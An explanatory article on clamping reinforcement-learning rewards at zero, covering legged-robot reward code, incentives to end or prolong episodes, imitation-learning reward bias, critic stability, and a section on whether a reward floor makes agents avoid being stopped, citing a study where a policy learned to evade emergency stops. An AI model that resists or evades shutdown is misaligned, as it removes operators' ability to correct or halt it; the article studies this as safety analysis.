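# Clamping Rewards at Zero in Reinforcement Learning: Effects on Stability and Incentives

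## What does it mean to clamp a reward at zero?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and adjusts itself to score higher. Clamping the reward at zero means replacing it with zero whenever it is negative. A reward r becomes max(0, r), and the learning algorithm uses only the result. Designers do this, for example, when they train robots to walk. A robot that loses points at every step may learn to fall over immediately to end the penalties, and large penalties can disrupt learning in other ways.

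Clamping a reward at zero takes one line of code, but it changes the agent's incentives. A robot whose reward has already dropped to zero, for example, loses nothing more by hitting its knee on a stair. The size of this effect depends on where in the calculation the clamp is applied and how often the reward would otherwise be negative.

### Rewards, returns and advantages

An agent is a program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained such a policy to steer a simulated four-legged robot, the ANYmal, over slopes, stairs and rubble. The policy picks new target positions for the joints fifty times per simulated second, and the robot receives a reward after each step. That reward is a weighted sum of nine terms.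 Two reward the robot for matching the commanded walking and turning speeds, and one encourages long strides. The other six are penalties for bobbing up and down, rolling and pitching, fast joint motion, motor torque, abrupt changes of target, and collisions of the knees and shanks. Most of what follows uses a simpler robot that gains reward for speed and loses it for torque and collisions.

An episode is one attempt, from the starting position to the next reset. A termination is an ending that the agent causes, which for the ANYmal robot happens when its body touches something. Rewards after a termination count as zero. Episodes also stop at a 20-second time limit, but in that case Rudin and colleagues add an estimate of the rewards the robot would have gone on to receive, so it loses future rewards only when it falls.

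What the training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards in the return. The ANYmal training used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead (two simulated seconds) was weighted at about 37%. Because the return includes later rewards, a step with a poor reward can still be worth taking if it leads to better ones.

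A second network, the critic, predicts the return from the robot's current state s; call the prediction V(s). The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the critic predicted. In its simplest form, it is

A(t) = r(t) + γ·V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)).

Suppose the critic predicts 2.0, the robot stumbles and earns nothing on that step, and the critic's prediction for the new position is 1.8. The advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 1.8 − 2.0, or about −0.22. (The ANYmal training used a version that blends these one-step differences over many steps.) Policy-gradient methods then change the policy's parameters in the direction A(t)·∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)), where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A reward of zero is therefore not neutral, since the update in this example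 makes the stumble less likely.

### Where the clamp goes

The raw reward r is the reward as the designer wrote it, and the clamped reward is max(0, r). The floor is the minimum that the clamp enforces, which is zero unless stated otherwise. For any other minimum m, max(m, r) works the same way. A step is at the floor when its raw reward is zero or less.

If the simple robot gets +1 for speed, −0.4 for torque and −0.9 for a collision on one step, its raw reward is −0.3. Clamping the sum raises this to 0, while clamping each term before adding gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, a perfect score for a step that included a collision. Clamping each term is much more drastic because a penalty term is never positive, so the clamp removes it on every step, good or bad. When the designer clamps only the sum, the penalties still count in full as long as the total stays above zero. With a collision penalty of 0.1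 instead of 0.9, for example, the robot would receive 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5.

A designer can also exempt a term from the clamp by adding it afterward. If the collision penalty is exempt, the robot receives max(0, 1 − 0.4) − 0.9 = −0.3, and a collision lowers the reward by 0.9 however badly the rest of the step went. "The reward is clamped at zero" can therefore describe three different rewards for the same step, and you can only tell which one a project used by reading its code.

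Ordinary errors can make the total reward negative. In the weights that Rudin and colleagues published, perfect tracking of the walking speed earns 1, perfect tracking of the turning speed earns 0.5, and the penalty for vertical motion is four times the square of its speed. Each term is also multiplied by the length of a step, which does not affect the sign. Suppose a robot is told to walk at 1 metre per second but walks at half that speed, turns correctly, and bobs at half a metre per second. It earns 0.37 for walking and 0.5 for turning, and loses 1.0 for bobbing, so its total is −0.13 before the torque penalty is subtracted. Early in training, when the robot is mostly flailing, many steps probably have negative totals.

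The stride term in the same reward can act as either a bonus or a penalty. It adds up the time each foot spent in the air minus half a second, so a foot that lands after 0.2 seconds contributes a negative amount. Clamping that term alone at zero would remove the penalty for short, shuffling steps.

Sometimes a designer wants to clamp a single term. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to the robot-training package LeggedGym-Ex, gives the example of an energy-efficiency bonus equal to forward speed divided by power, clamped at zero. A robot that walks backwards gets no bonus. Without the clamp, it would get a penalty that grew as it used less power.

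The clamp can also apply either to each step's reward or to the episode's total. Suppose an episode has three steps with raw rewards of +0.5, −0.3 and +0.2, and ignore discounting. Clamping every step gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. Clamping the total gives max(0, 0.4) = 0.4, because the bad step still lowers the total by its full 0.3. Clamping every step never gives a smaller result than clamping the total, because it discards losses instead of subtracting them from the gains. For a language model that gets a single score for a whole answer, the two methods give the same result.

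Clamping the advantage is different from clamping the reward, since an advantage compares an outcome with a prediction. If the critic predicts a return of 0.6 and the robot gets 0.4, the advantage is −0.2, even if every raw reward along the way was positive. Replacing that −0.2 with zero would remove the update that makes the action less likely, so the policy would learn only from outcomes that beat the prediction. Clamping the reward makes every return non-negative, as long as nothing negative is added after the clamp, but advantages can still be positive or negative.

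### Clipping, rescaling and shifting

Of the operations with similar names or purposes, two-sided reward clipping is the most similar to clamping at zero, but it imposes a maximum as well as a minimum. The machine-learning library PyTorch has a *RewardClipping* component with a separate setting for each bound. With bounds of −1 and 1, as is common for agents that play Atari games, penalties stay negative but cannot go below −1. With a minimum of zero and no maximum, the same component clamps rewards at zero. Because both operations can be called "clipping," readers need to know the bounds a paper used to tell what happened to the penalties.

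Rescaling multiplies every reward by a positive constant, and shifting adds a constant to every reward. The table shows the result of applying each operation to four raw rewards.

| Raw reward | Clamp at zero | Clip to [−1, 1] | Multiply by 0.1 | Add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 4.7 |
| −5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Rescaling and shifting keep all four rewards distinct and in order, and both are reversible if the constant is known. Clamping is irreversible because a clamped reward of 0 might have been −0.3 or −5. Two-sided clipping also loses information, but only about rewards beyond its bounds, so −2 and −5 would both become −1. Rescaling also doesn't change how policies rank by return. Shifting preserves that ranking only when all episodes are the same length. Otherwise, each extra step adds another 5 to the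 return, which makes prolonging the episode more attractive.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm that trained the ANYmal, clips a probability ratio and leaves rewards unchanged, so a reward of −5 enters the advantage calculation as −5. The ratio, ρ, is the probability that the updated policy gives to an action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For an action with advantage A, PPO maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A. Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective on that batch of data. The same is true of making an action with a negative advantage even less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%. This limits how far one batch can move the policy.

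In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, the option that clips rewards is called only_positive_rewards, which is easy to miss because the name doesn't include "clip". The file also lists separate clipping options for the robot's observations, its actions, the PPO ratio, the critic's loss and the size of the gradient, but none of these changes a reward.

### The clamp in legged_gym

That option comes from legged_gym, the training software that Rudin and colleagues released with their paper. The paper lists the nine reward terms and their weights but doesn't mention a clamp, so someone who rebuilt the reward from the paper alone would train on a different reward from someone who used the software with the option on. According to a comment in the code, the option "avoids early termination problems", meaning that the agent learns to end episodes early to escape further penalties. The option's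 name is slightly misleading, because rewards can be zero and penalties still reduce the total until it reaches zero.

LeggedGym-Ex is a later package that keeps most of legged_gym's interfaces, and its documentation sets out the reward calculation. Before training starts, the setup routine drops every term whose weight is zero and multiplies the remaining weights by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds by default. Then, on each step, the calculation runs as follows (in simplified notation):

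```
total = 0
for each term k except termination:
    x      = weight[k] * value[k]
    total  = total + x
    log[k] = log[k] + x
if only_positive_rewards:
    total = max(0, total)
if termination has a weight:
    total = total + weight[termination] * (1 if the robot failed, else 0)
```

This clamps the sum of the reward terms at each step. MetaUrban, a simulator for agents in city streets, has a similar switch called no_negative_reward, which also acts on a step's reward after the steering and speed terms are included.

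The setup code in LeggedGym-Ex skips the termination term when it builds the list for the loop, and LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, the reference page for the robot class, applies the termination penalty after clipping the reward. A fall can therefore push the reward below zero even when the clipped reward is already zero. If the penalty came before the clipping, a robot that was flailing badly enough would receive no extra penalty for falling. *Case Study*, a set of notes on the legged_gym code, explains that the program checks for termination before it computes the reward and resets the fallen robots afterward, so the penalty can be applied in the same step.

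By default, though, LeggedGym-Ex turns only_positive_rewards on but applies no termination penalty, because it sets the penalty's weight to −0.0 and the setup routine drops it. Designers who do want the penalty may also find it smaller than they expect. The guide to custom rewards suggests weights between −1 and −10, but the setup routine multiplies every weight by 0.02, and a fall happens only once, so a weight of −10 becomes a single penalty of 0.2. With the ANYmal's tracking weights, a step of perfect tracking gives a reward of 0.03, so the penalty cancels about seven such steps, or 0.13 seconds of walking. A competent robot loses more from the future rewards it misses by falling, which at 0.03 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 add up to a return of 3.

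The logs also need careful reading, because the loop records each weighted term before the clamp, so they include penalties that never reach the learning algorithm. Suppose the simple robot takes the step described earlier, with terms of +1 for speed, −0.4 for torque and −0.9 for collisions, and then another with +1, −0.4 and −0.1. The logs show +2.0 for speed, −0.8 for torque and −1.0 for collisions, a total of 0.2, but the algorithm received 0 and then 0.5. Almost all of the logged collision penalty came from the first step, where 0.6 points of it brought the reward down to zero and the remaining 0.3 had no effect. A designer who saw the −1.0 on a chart could easily conclude that the full penalty was reaching the algorithm and that the robot was failing to respond to it.

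The debugging routine in the LeggedGym-Ex guide can mislead in a similar way. It prints the average of each term before weighting and then the total after the clamp, so the terms may not add up to the total. A better check uses two quantities that the software already logs. The learning library that accompanies legged_gym logs the mean reward per episode after the clamp. The logs of the separate terms hold the unclamped amounts, divided by the maximum episode length in seconds. Multiplying those amounts by that length, 20, and adding them up gives the unclamped total per episode. Subtracting this from the clamped total gives roughly the penalty that the clamp removed.

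## How does a floor change whether the agent ends or prolongs an episode?

Termination bias is an agent's tendency to end an episode early to avoid further penalties. A floor at zero removes this bias because no step can give a negative reward. But a floor can create the opposite problem, survival bias, in which the agent prolongs an episode to collect more reward when it should finish the task.

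### Falling over to escape penalties

Suppose the simple robot loses 0.5 per step for 200 steps while it learns to keep its balance, and then gains 1 per step from there on. With γ = 0.99, its return from the start is

−0.5 × (1 − 0.99^200) / 0.01 + 0.99^200 × 1 / 0.01 ≈ −43.3 + 13.4 ≈ −30.

Without the clamp, a robot that falls at once gets a return of 0, while one that continues gets a negative return. A robot that learns to fall is therefore maximising its return correctly, and a better learning algorithm would only make it fall sooner. With the clamp, the first 200 steps count as zero, so continuing gives a return of about +13, which is higher than the return from falling.

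Whether falling is the better choice depends on how long the bad stretch lasts. If it lasts n steps, the raw return is −50 + 150 × 0.99^n, which stays positive up to n = 109. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to the later good steps. With γ = 0.998, the robot could lose reward for 548 steps before falling became the better choice.

The problem is worse in real training than in this example, because an untrained robot has never experienced the good steps. If it flails without falling, the critic learns to predict about −50, the value of losing 0.5 per step forever. An action that then makes the robot fall has an advantage of −0.5 + 0 − (−50) = 49.5, so the update makes falling much more likely. With the clamp, the critic predicts 0 and the fall has an advantage of 0. This removes the incentive to fall, but the robot has no incentive to avoid falling until it finds a step with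 a positive reward.

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy for the A1, a four-legged robot. At each step, the robot earned up to 7 points for moving forward and lost points under nine penalties for things such as sideways movement, motor work, hard footfalls and jerky torques. An episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, and ended early if the body dropped below 0.28 metres or tilted too far. According to the supplement, when the penalties were at full strength from the beginning, the robot "learns to fall because of the penalty terms". The main text describes a different failure, in which the robot learns to stay in place. Both are plausible results of the same reward, since standing still avoids most of the penalties for movement and falling avoids all later penalties.

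Kumar and colleagues fixed this by weakening the penalties at first. They multiplied eight of the nine by a number k that started at 0.03, and after each training iteration they replaced k with k^0.997, which moves it gradually toward 1. A clumsy step with 2 points for forward motion and 10 points of these penalties would total −8 at full strength but +1.7 at the start of training. By this formula, k reaches 0.5 after about 540 iterations and 0.9 after about 1,170. Training ran for 15,000 iterations, so the robot trained mostly under nearly full penalties, and by then it could already walk. Unlike a clamp, this schedule always gives a very bad step a lower reward than a slightly bad one.

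*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler experiment, in which a controller with one adjustable parameter balanced a simulated pendulum. The paper plots the average cost of each parameter setting, where each step cost the squared angle plus the squared torque. Ending episodes when the pendulum tipped by more than 2 radians created a new local optimum, at which the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to avoid further costs. An optimiser that started near this setting could get stuck there.

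The false optimum disappeared when Hämäläinen and colleagues either added an alive bonus, a constant reward for every step before termination, or replaced each cost x with a reward of e^(−x), which lies between 0 and 1. They suggest combining termination with such exponential rewards by default, because the designer then has no bonus or penalty to tune. They also argue that earlier papers did not sufficiently stress the danger of mixing termination with negative rewards. Their experiment tests the effect of the reward's sign, not clamping. The exponential still gives costs of 4 and 9 different rewards, though small ones (0.018 and 0.0001), whereas a clamp would make both zero.

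Even small losses can give an agent reason to end an episode. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an agent that received an extra negative reward meant to work like fear. The reward was small, but the agent received it at every step, so ending the game became the optimal choice.

NVIDIA's *Training Tips*, a guide from a team that trains robot policies, lists a drop to zero in the plot of episode length as a symptom to watch for. As an immediate fix, it recommends a larger termination penalty. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 30 for walking to score higher than an immediate fall. But NVIDIA warns that the right penalty differs between tasks and can shift during training. It prefers value-bootstrapped terminations, which make ending an episode neither a gain nor a loss.

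With a floor at zero, ending an episode never earns a higher return than continuing it if both actions earn the same immediate reward, and this requires no tuning. The action that ends the episode has a return of r(t), while the one that continues it has a return of r(t) + γ·G(t+1). G(t+1) cannot be negative because no clamped reward is negative, however bad the raw rewards are and however long they stay bad.

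The argument assumes that both actions earn the same reward on the current step. A robot that gains 1 per step forever has a discounted return of 100, so a dive that earned 150 and ended the episode would still be worth taking. The argument can also fail if the designer adds penalties after the clamp for events during the episode, such as collisions. These penalties can make the return from continuing negative again, so the robot may gain by falling. A termination penalty added after the clamp doesn't have this effect, because the robot incurs it only by ending the episode.

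### Adding a constant to every reward

An alive bonus is a shift, so it can change the ranking of policies only when episodes differ in length. Adding c to each reward in an episode of N steps changes the return from G to

G + c × (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ) = G + c / (1 − γ) − γ^N × c / (1 − γ).

The middle term is the same for every episode. The last term acts as a penalty of c / (1 − γ) for ending the episode, discounted over the N steps before it ends. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.5 per step is equivalent to a termination penalty of 50. In the balancing example, the return from continuing rises from about −30 to about +20, while an immediate fall still gives 0.

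Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. A robot that earns 0.5 per step does best to keep walking. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes it lose 0.5 per step, so it does best to end the episode by falling, even though the steps still rank in the same order from best to worst.

The clamp has a similar form, max(0, r) = r + max(0, −r). It works like an alive bonus that the agent receives only on bad steps and that always equals the loss. A step worth −0.5 gets a bonus of 0.5 and a step worth −5 gets a bonus of 5, so the worst steps receive the largest bonus. Because the bonus matches the loss, the clamp works without tuning, while a constant bonus of 0.5 would fail for a robot that loses 2 per step.

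### Putting off the finish

Now suppose that finishing a task pays 10 and ends the episode. The agent can instead dawdle, alternating between a step worth +0.4 and a step worth −0.6. A robot might do this by approaching its target and backing away again. With γ = 0.99, the return from dawdling forever is

raw: (0.4 − 0.99 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ −10

clamped: 0.4 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ +20.

The agent should finish immediately with raw rewards but never finish with clamped rewards. Under clamping, finishing now is worth 10, while looping for two more steps and then finishing is worth 10.2 (0.4 from the loop plus 9.8 from the delayed finish). The agent faces the same choice after every loop, so it should keep looping.

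The designer could fix this case by setting the reward for finishing above about 20, but the required amount depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.998, prolonging the episode yields a discounted return of about 100, so a finishing reward that works in one training run can fail in another where only the discount factor is higher. A language model that receives a separate score for each reasoning step can likewise gain from longer answers.

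A clamp produces survival bias only if the agent can collect some positive reward repeatedly. If a task gives only a reward of 10 for finishing and a penalty of 0.1 per step, the clamp removes the penalty, and the agent still gains nothing by prolonging the episode. Discounting still favours finishing sooner, but the incentive is weaker because a one-step delay reduces the return by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

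For walking robots and animated characters, the incentive to prolong episodes is usually useful. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to reproduce recorded movements, gave a fallen character zero reward for the rest of the episode and described this as a way to discourage falling. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues, 2021) relied on the same effect to train a two-legged and a four-legged robot. An episode ended if the robot's centre of mass strayed too far from a reference path. Until then, each step earned between 0 and 1, with more for using less energy and torque. Wasteful movement reduced the reward but never made it negative, so the robot could always gain by staying near the path longer. A robot meant to fetch something and stop would need a different reward.

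### What imitation learning shows about the sign of rewards

Most robot projects change the reward and several other things at once, which makes the effect of the reward's sign hard to isolate. Imitation learning allows a cleaner comparison. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations with the help of a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. Both increase with D, so they rank individual actions in the same order, and any difference in how they affect episode length comes from their numerical values.

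*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a three-state example in which the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Under the positive reward, the first move earns 0.3 and the move to the goal earns 0.477. Going back from the second state to the first earns about zero, because the expert never does it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing collects the 0.3 twice and has a return of 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the first move earned less than 0.01.

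In one of their experiments, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every action earned the same positive reward and the agent learned nothing about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it loses its balance, this agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A constant positive reward is enough to teach the robot to stay upright, which is most of what Hopper requires. In another experiment, a robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. It failed completely when trained with the positive reward and 600 human demonstrations.

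Kostrikov and colleagues traced both results to the zero reward that an agent implicitly receives after an episode ends. They instead treat the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for being there. The discriminator gives more reward to behaviour that resembles the expert's, so entering the absorbing state earns more if the expert finishes the task, and falling earns less if the expert keeps hopping until time runs out. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

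Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, allowed both positive and negative rewards. Their argument starts with a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert action and 0 for anything else. An agent can follow the expert until one step before the goal and then alternate between a wrong action and a right one. From that point, finishing adds R to its return, while looping adds γR / (1 − γ²). Looping therefore gives a higher return whenever γ is above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, it gives about 50 times as much as finishing.

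If a wrong action instead gives a reward of −R, looping adds −R / (1 + γ), which is always worse than finishing. Jena and colleagues call a reward that can take either sign "neutral", and use log D − log(1 − D). The derivation applies to the clamp because clamping rewards of R and −R at zero gives R and 0, the rewards that make looping worthwhile.

They then tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end early when the agent makes a mistake, such as opening the wrong door or stepping into lava. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

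| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5, a negative constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

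In all five worlds, agents with the positive reward almost always continued until the time limit. The constant negative reward carried no information about the task, but agents trained with it still solved Empty, where reaching the goal is the only way to stop the losses. In GoToDoor, they went to the nearest of the four doors, regardless of its colour.

The gap between the positive reward and the others is too large to be chance. The evidence for neutral rewards over negative ones is weaker, because each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes per run, so 93% and 97% differ by only two or three episodes out of 60. The absorbing-state method did poorly in the worlds with several endings, and Jena and colleagues think this is because it uses one learned reward for every kind of ending. However, they tested their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm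 from the original.

Neutral rewards can also be mostly positive or mostly negative for part of training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell apart from an expert, so log D − log(1 − D) is mostly negative at first, and agents often learn to end their episodes early. A reward that can take either sign may therefore still favor shorter or longer episodes at some stages of training.

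*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for a bias toward ending or prolonging episodes. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to continue in the first and stop in the second. An unbiased algorithm should pass both.

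They ran three public implementations of GAIL on the pair, training each one 15 times. Two matched the expert when steps earned +1 and did worse than random actions when steps earned −1. The third did the opposite. An implementation can therefore score very well on a benchmark only because its bias happens to suit the task. If a designer clamped the −1 rewards at zero, every policy in that test would have a return of 0, and the agent would have no reason to end or prolong the episode.

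### Ideal agents and death

The same dependence on sign appears in the theory of ideal agents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is incomputable, so no one can build it. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further actions.

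An agent of this kind provably behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero. A dead agent adds nothing to the sum of rewards, just as a fallen robot adds nothing to its return, so the reward is effectively zero even though the designer never chose that value.

Two further theorems cover an agent that already knows how its environment works. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids death whenever an alternative has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, every alternative has a negative value, so the agent chooses death. Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 reverses the agent's behaviour. In standard models, such a shift doesn't affect an agent's choices, but it does here because the reward for death stays at zero while all the others move.

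Clamping at zero makes every reward non-negative, so the agent avoids certain death whenever it can expect a positive reward. If its rewards will be zero whatever it does, living and dying have equal value. Martin and colleagues leave out this case because the agent has no real decision to make.

### Does a floor make an agent avoid being stopped?

If a stop by a human operator counts as a termination, an agent that expects positive rewards gets a higher return by avoiding the stop, even without a clamp. For example, an ANYmal stopped while walking well would lose about 3 in future return, the same as if it had fallen.

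The clamp matters most when the agent is being penalized. Suppose a delivery robot is stuck against a door and loses 0.5 per step for scraping it. With raw rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is worth −50 and being stopped is worth 0, so the robot does better if it is stopped. With clamped rewards, continuing is worth at least 0, and more if the robot might get free and earn something later. The floor therefore removes the reason heavy penalties give an agent to accept being stopped in the situations where an operator would most want to stop it.

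*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) provides direct evidence that trained policies respond to this kind of incentive. In one experiment, a partly competent policy for landing a simulated spacecraft was trained further while a supervisor program could trigger an emergency stop. The added reward was zero at every step, including the step with the stop, so the policy should have stayed as it was. But each stop was also recorded as a termination, which cut off all later value. The policy learned to avoid the stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

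Pronovost and colleagues normally avoid this by recording the stop as a truncation, which keeps the estimate of later rewards, as the ANYmal training did at its time limit. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the critic's target changes from −e to −e + γ·V(s′), where s′ is the next state. The way the training code records a stop can therefore give the agent an incentive to avoid it, even when no one has written a penalty for being stopped.

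In this result, the policy's own movements determined whether the supervisor stopped it, and it was stopped many times during training. Other systems trained with non-negative rewards won't necessarily resist being switched off. Training strengthens behaviours that the policy tries and that lead to higher returns. If none of its actions can affect the operator's switch, or if no one uses the switch during training, the policy gets no practice at avoiding it. A system that can plan might still work out that a shutdown would reduce its reward, but that depends on what it has learned to pursue, and the sign of its training rewards doesn't determine that.

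Martin and colleagues similarly warn that agents people can actually build may not behave as their theorems describe. One difference is how an agent learns about death. AIXI has a single life, and each danger it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe, because it can never observe its own death. A robot in training, however, goes through thousands of episodes, and the data from every fall goes into the next update.

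Negative rewards also have problems as a way to make an agent easy to stop. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest them as a safeguard, because an agent that gains by dying would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. But they add that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The A1 that learned to fall is a minor example, since it ended the episode as quickly as it could and never did its job.

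Another line of work tries to remove the incentive either to end an episode early or to prolong it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Their agents move around a grid, collect coins and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. The aim is for an agent to choose at random between a shorter and a longer game, and to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. A floor can't generally produce this indifference, because the agent is still trained to maximise return across episodes of different lengths, and every positive reward in the extra steps adds to the return of the longer episode.

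## Does a floor make training more stable?

Large penalties can disrupt training by distorting the critic's predictions, even when the agent has no reason to end its episodes early. A floor at zero limits this distortion, but it also makes some outcomes look less bad to the critic than they are. Experiments show that limiting a large penalty can rescue a training run that would otherwise fail. However, the clearest of these experiments did not use a floor, and there is little direct evidence on how much a floor helps a walking robot.

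### How one large penalty distorts the critic

The critic learns from return targets, which are estimates of the return based on the latest data. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots that uses the training method of Rudin and colleagues, computes each target as A(t) + V(s(t)), the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. Training then reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the target.

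Suppose 99 predictions in a batch are off by 1, and one is off by 100 because of an unexpected collision. The squared errors add up to 99 × 1² + 100² = 10,099, and the collision accounts for 99% of the total. Its share of the critic's update is smaller because the slope of a squared error is proportional to the error. But the collision still affects the update about as much as the other 99 steps combined, and more if their errors have different signs and partly cancel.

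The critic uses the same network for every state, so an update that fits the collision also shifts its predictions for ordinary steps. Worse predictions make the advantages that the policy learns from worse too. Limiting the size of the gradient, as many projects do, shrinks the whole update, so the collision still accounts for half of it and the 99 ordinary steps have less influence than before.

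One penalty also affects many targets, since each target includes later rewards. If the targets are full returns with γ = 0.99, an unexpected loss of 50 lowers the target by 50 on the step where it happens, by about 30 on the step 50 steps earlier, and by about 18 on the step 100 steps earlier. With a floor at zero, a collision that would have cut a step's reward from 1 to −49 cuts it only to 0, so no target falls by more than 1.

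If every clamped reward lies between 0 and R, every return lies between 0 and R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For the ANYmal, returns lie between 0 and 3, ignoring the small stride bonus. A floor does not limit large positive rewards, so the upper limit comes from the tracking terms, which cannot exceed their weights.

A large penalty also does less harm once the critic can predict it, because the squared error depends on the gap between the predicted and actual return, not on the size of the penalty. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that lost 200 points whenever it fell or lifted its legs above its body. Reinforcement learning achieved better task rewards and more robust walking with this penalty than without it. A robot usually tips before it falls, so a critic can learn which positions are dangerous, and the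 penalty then helps the policy avoid them. Clamping the reward at zero after applying the penalty would have removed the penalty's effect.

### Trading variance for bias

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are common enough to make an ordinary average unreliable. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options with random rewards and must find the one with the highest average. Its simplest remedy is a truncated average, which counts a reward as zero if its magnitude exceeds a threshold B.

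The truncated average is biased, because the discarded rewards no longer contribute to it. But it varies less from sample to sample, because no single reward can move it far. If the average squared reward is at most u, the bias is at most u/B, so a higher threshold reduces the bias. A higher threshold also admits larger rewards, which adds random error in proportion to B/n for n observations. Bubeck and colleagues therefore raise the threshold as the data accumulate. For observation number t, it is

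B(t) = √(u·t / log(1/δ)),

where δ is the probability of a larger error that the designer is willing to accept. With u = 1 and δ = 5%, the threshold is about 5.8 for the 100th observation and 58 for the 10,000th, so the bias shrinks toward zero.

Truncation helps most when the designer wants to be nearly certain of the estimate. With δ at 1 in 10,000 and a variance of 1, the error bound is about 12/√n for the truncated average and 173/√n for the ordinary one. The second bound is somewhat pessimistic, but for some distributions the ordinary average has an error of about 50/√n at that level of certainty.

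A clamp at zero makes a similar trade, but its threshold never moves, so its bias never shrinks. Suppose that each time a robot attempts a stair, it has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and a 10% chance of a reward of −20. The true average is −1.1, while the clamped average is 0.9, which is too high by 2. The average of n raw rewards is unbiased, with a typical error of 6.3/√n. After four attempts, this error is about 3.2, so the clamped average is more accurate. The two are about equally accurate after ten attempts. After 100, the raw average is typically off by 0.6, while the clamped average is still off by about 2.

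With Bubeck and colleagues' rule, again at δ = 5%, the agent would ignore a loss of 20 during the first 29 attempts and count it in full from the 30th. This suggests that a permanent floor makes most sense when data are scarce. Robot simulators run thousands of copies of a robot at once, so much of the noise averages out and the bias matters more.

Bubeck and colleagues also point out that their truncation is centred "quite arbitrarily, around zero", so adding the same constant to every reward can change which option the agent chooses. The clamp has the same weakness, because the constant changes which rewards fall below zero.

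Their proofs assume that the rewards from each option are independent, but a critic's targets depend on one another and on the critic's own predictions. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) extends the idea to critics that are linear functions of a state's features. Its algorithm skips any update whose gradient exceeds a limit, and it raises that limit over time. In a simulation with 64 states, an ordinary critic's error failed to settle and sometimes grew, while the modified critic converged.

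A floor at zero would not have helped in that simulation. The noise that Cayci and Eryilmaz added to the rewards could not go below −2.5 but had no upper limit, so the outliers were all large positive rewards. A floor would have changed many of the ordinary rewards and kept every outlier. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) presents a method that uses half of the samples to set a lower and an upper cutoff, clips the other half to that range, and averages the clipped values. Because the cutoffs come from the data, the range is mostly negative if most rewards are negative.

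### Capping a single penalty

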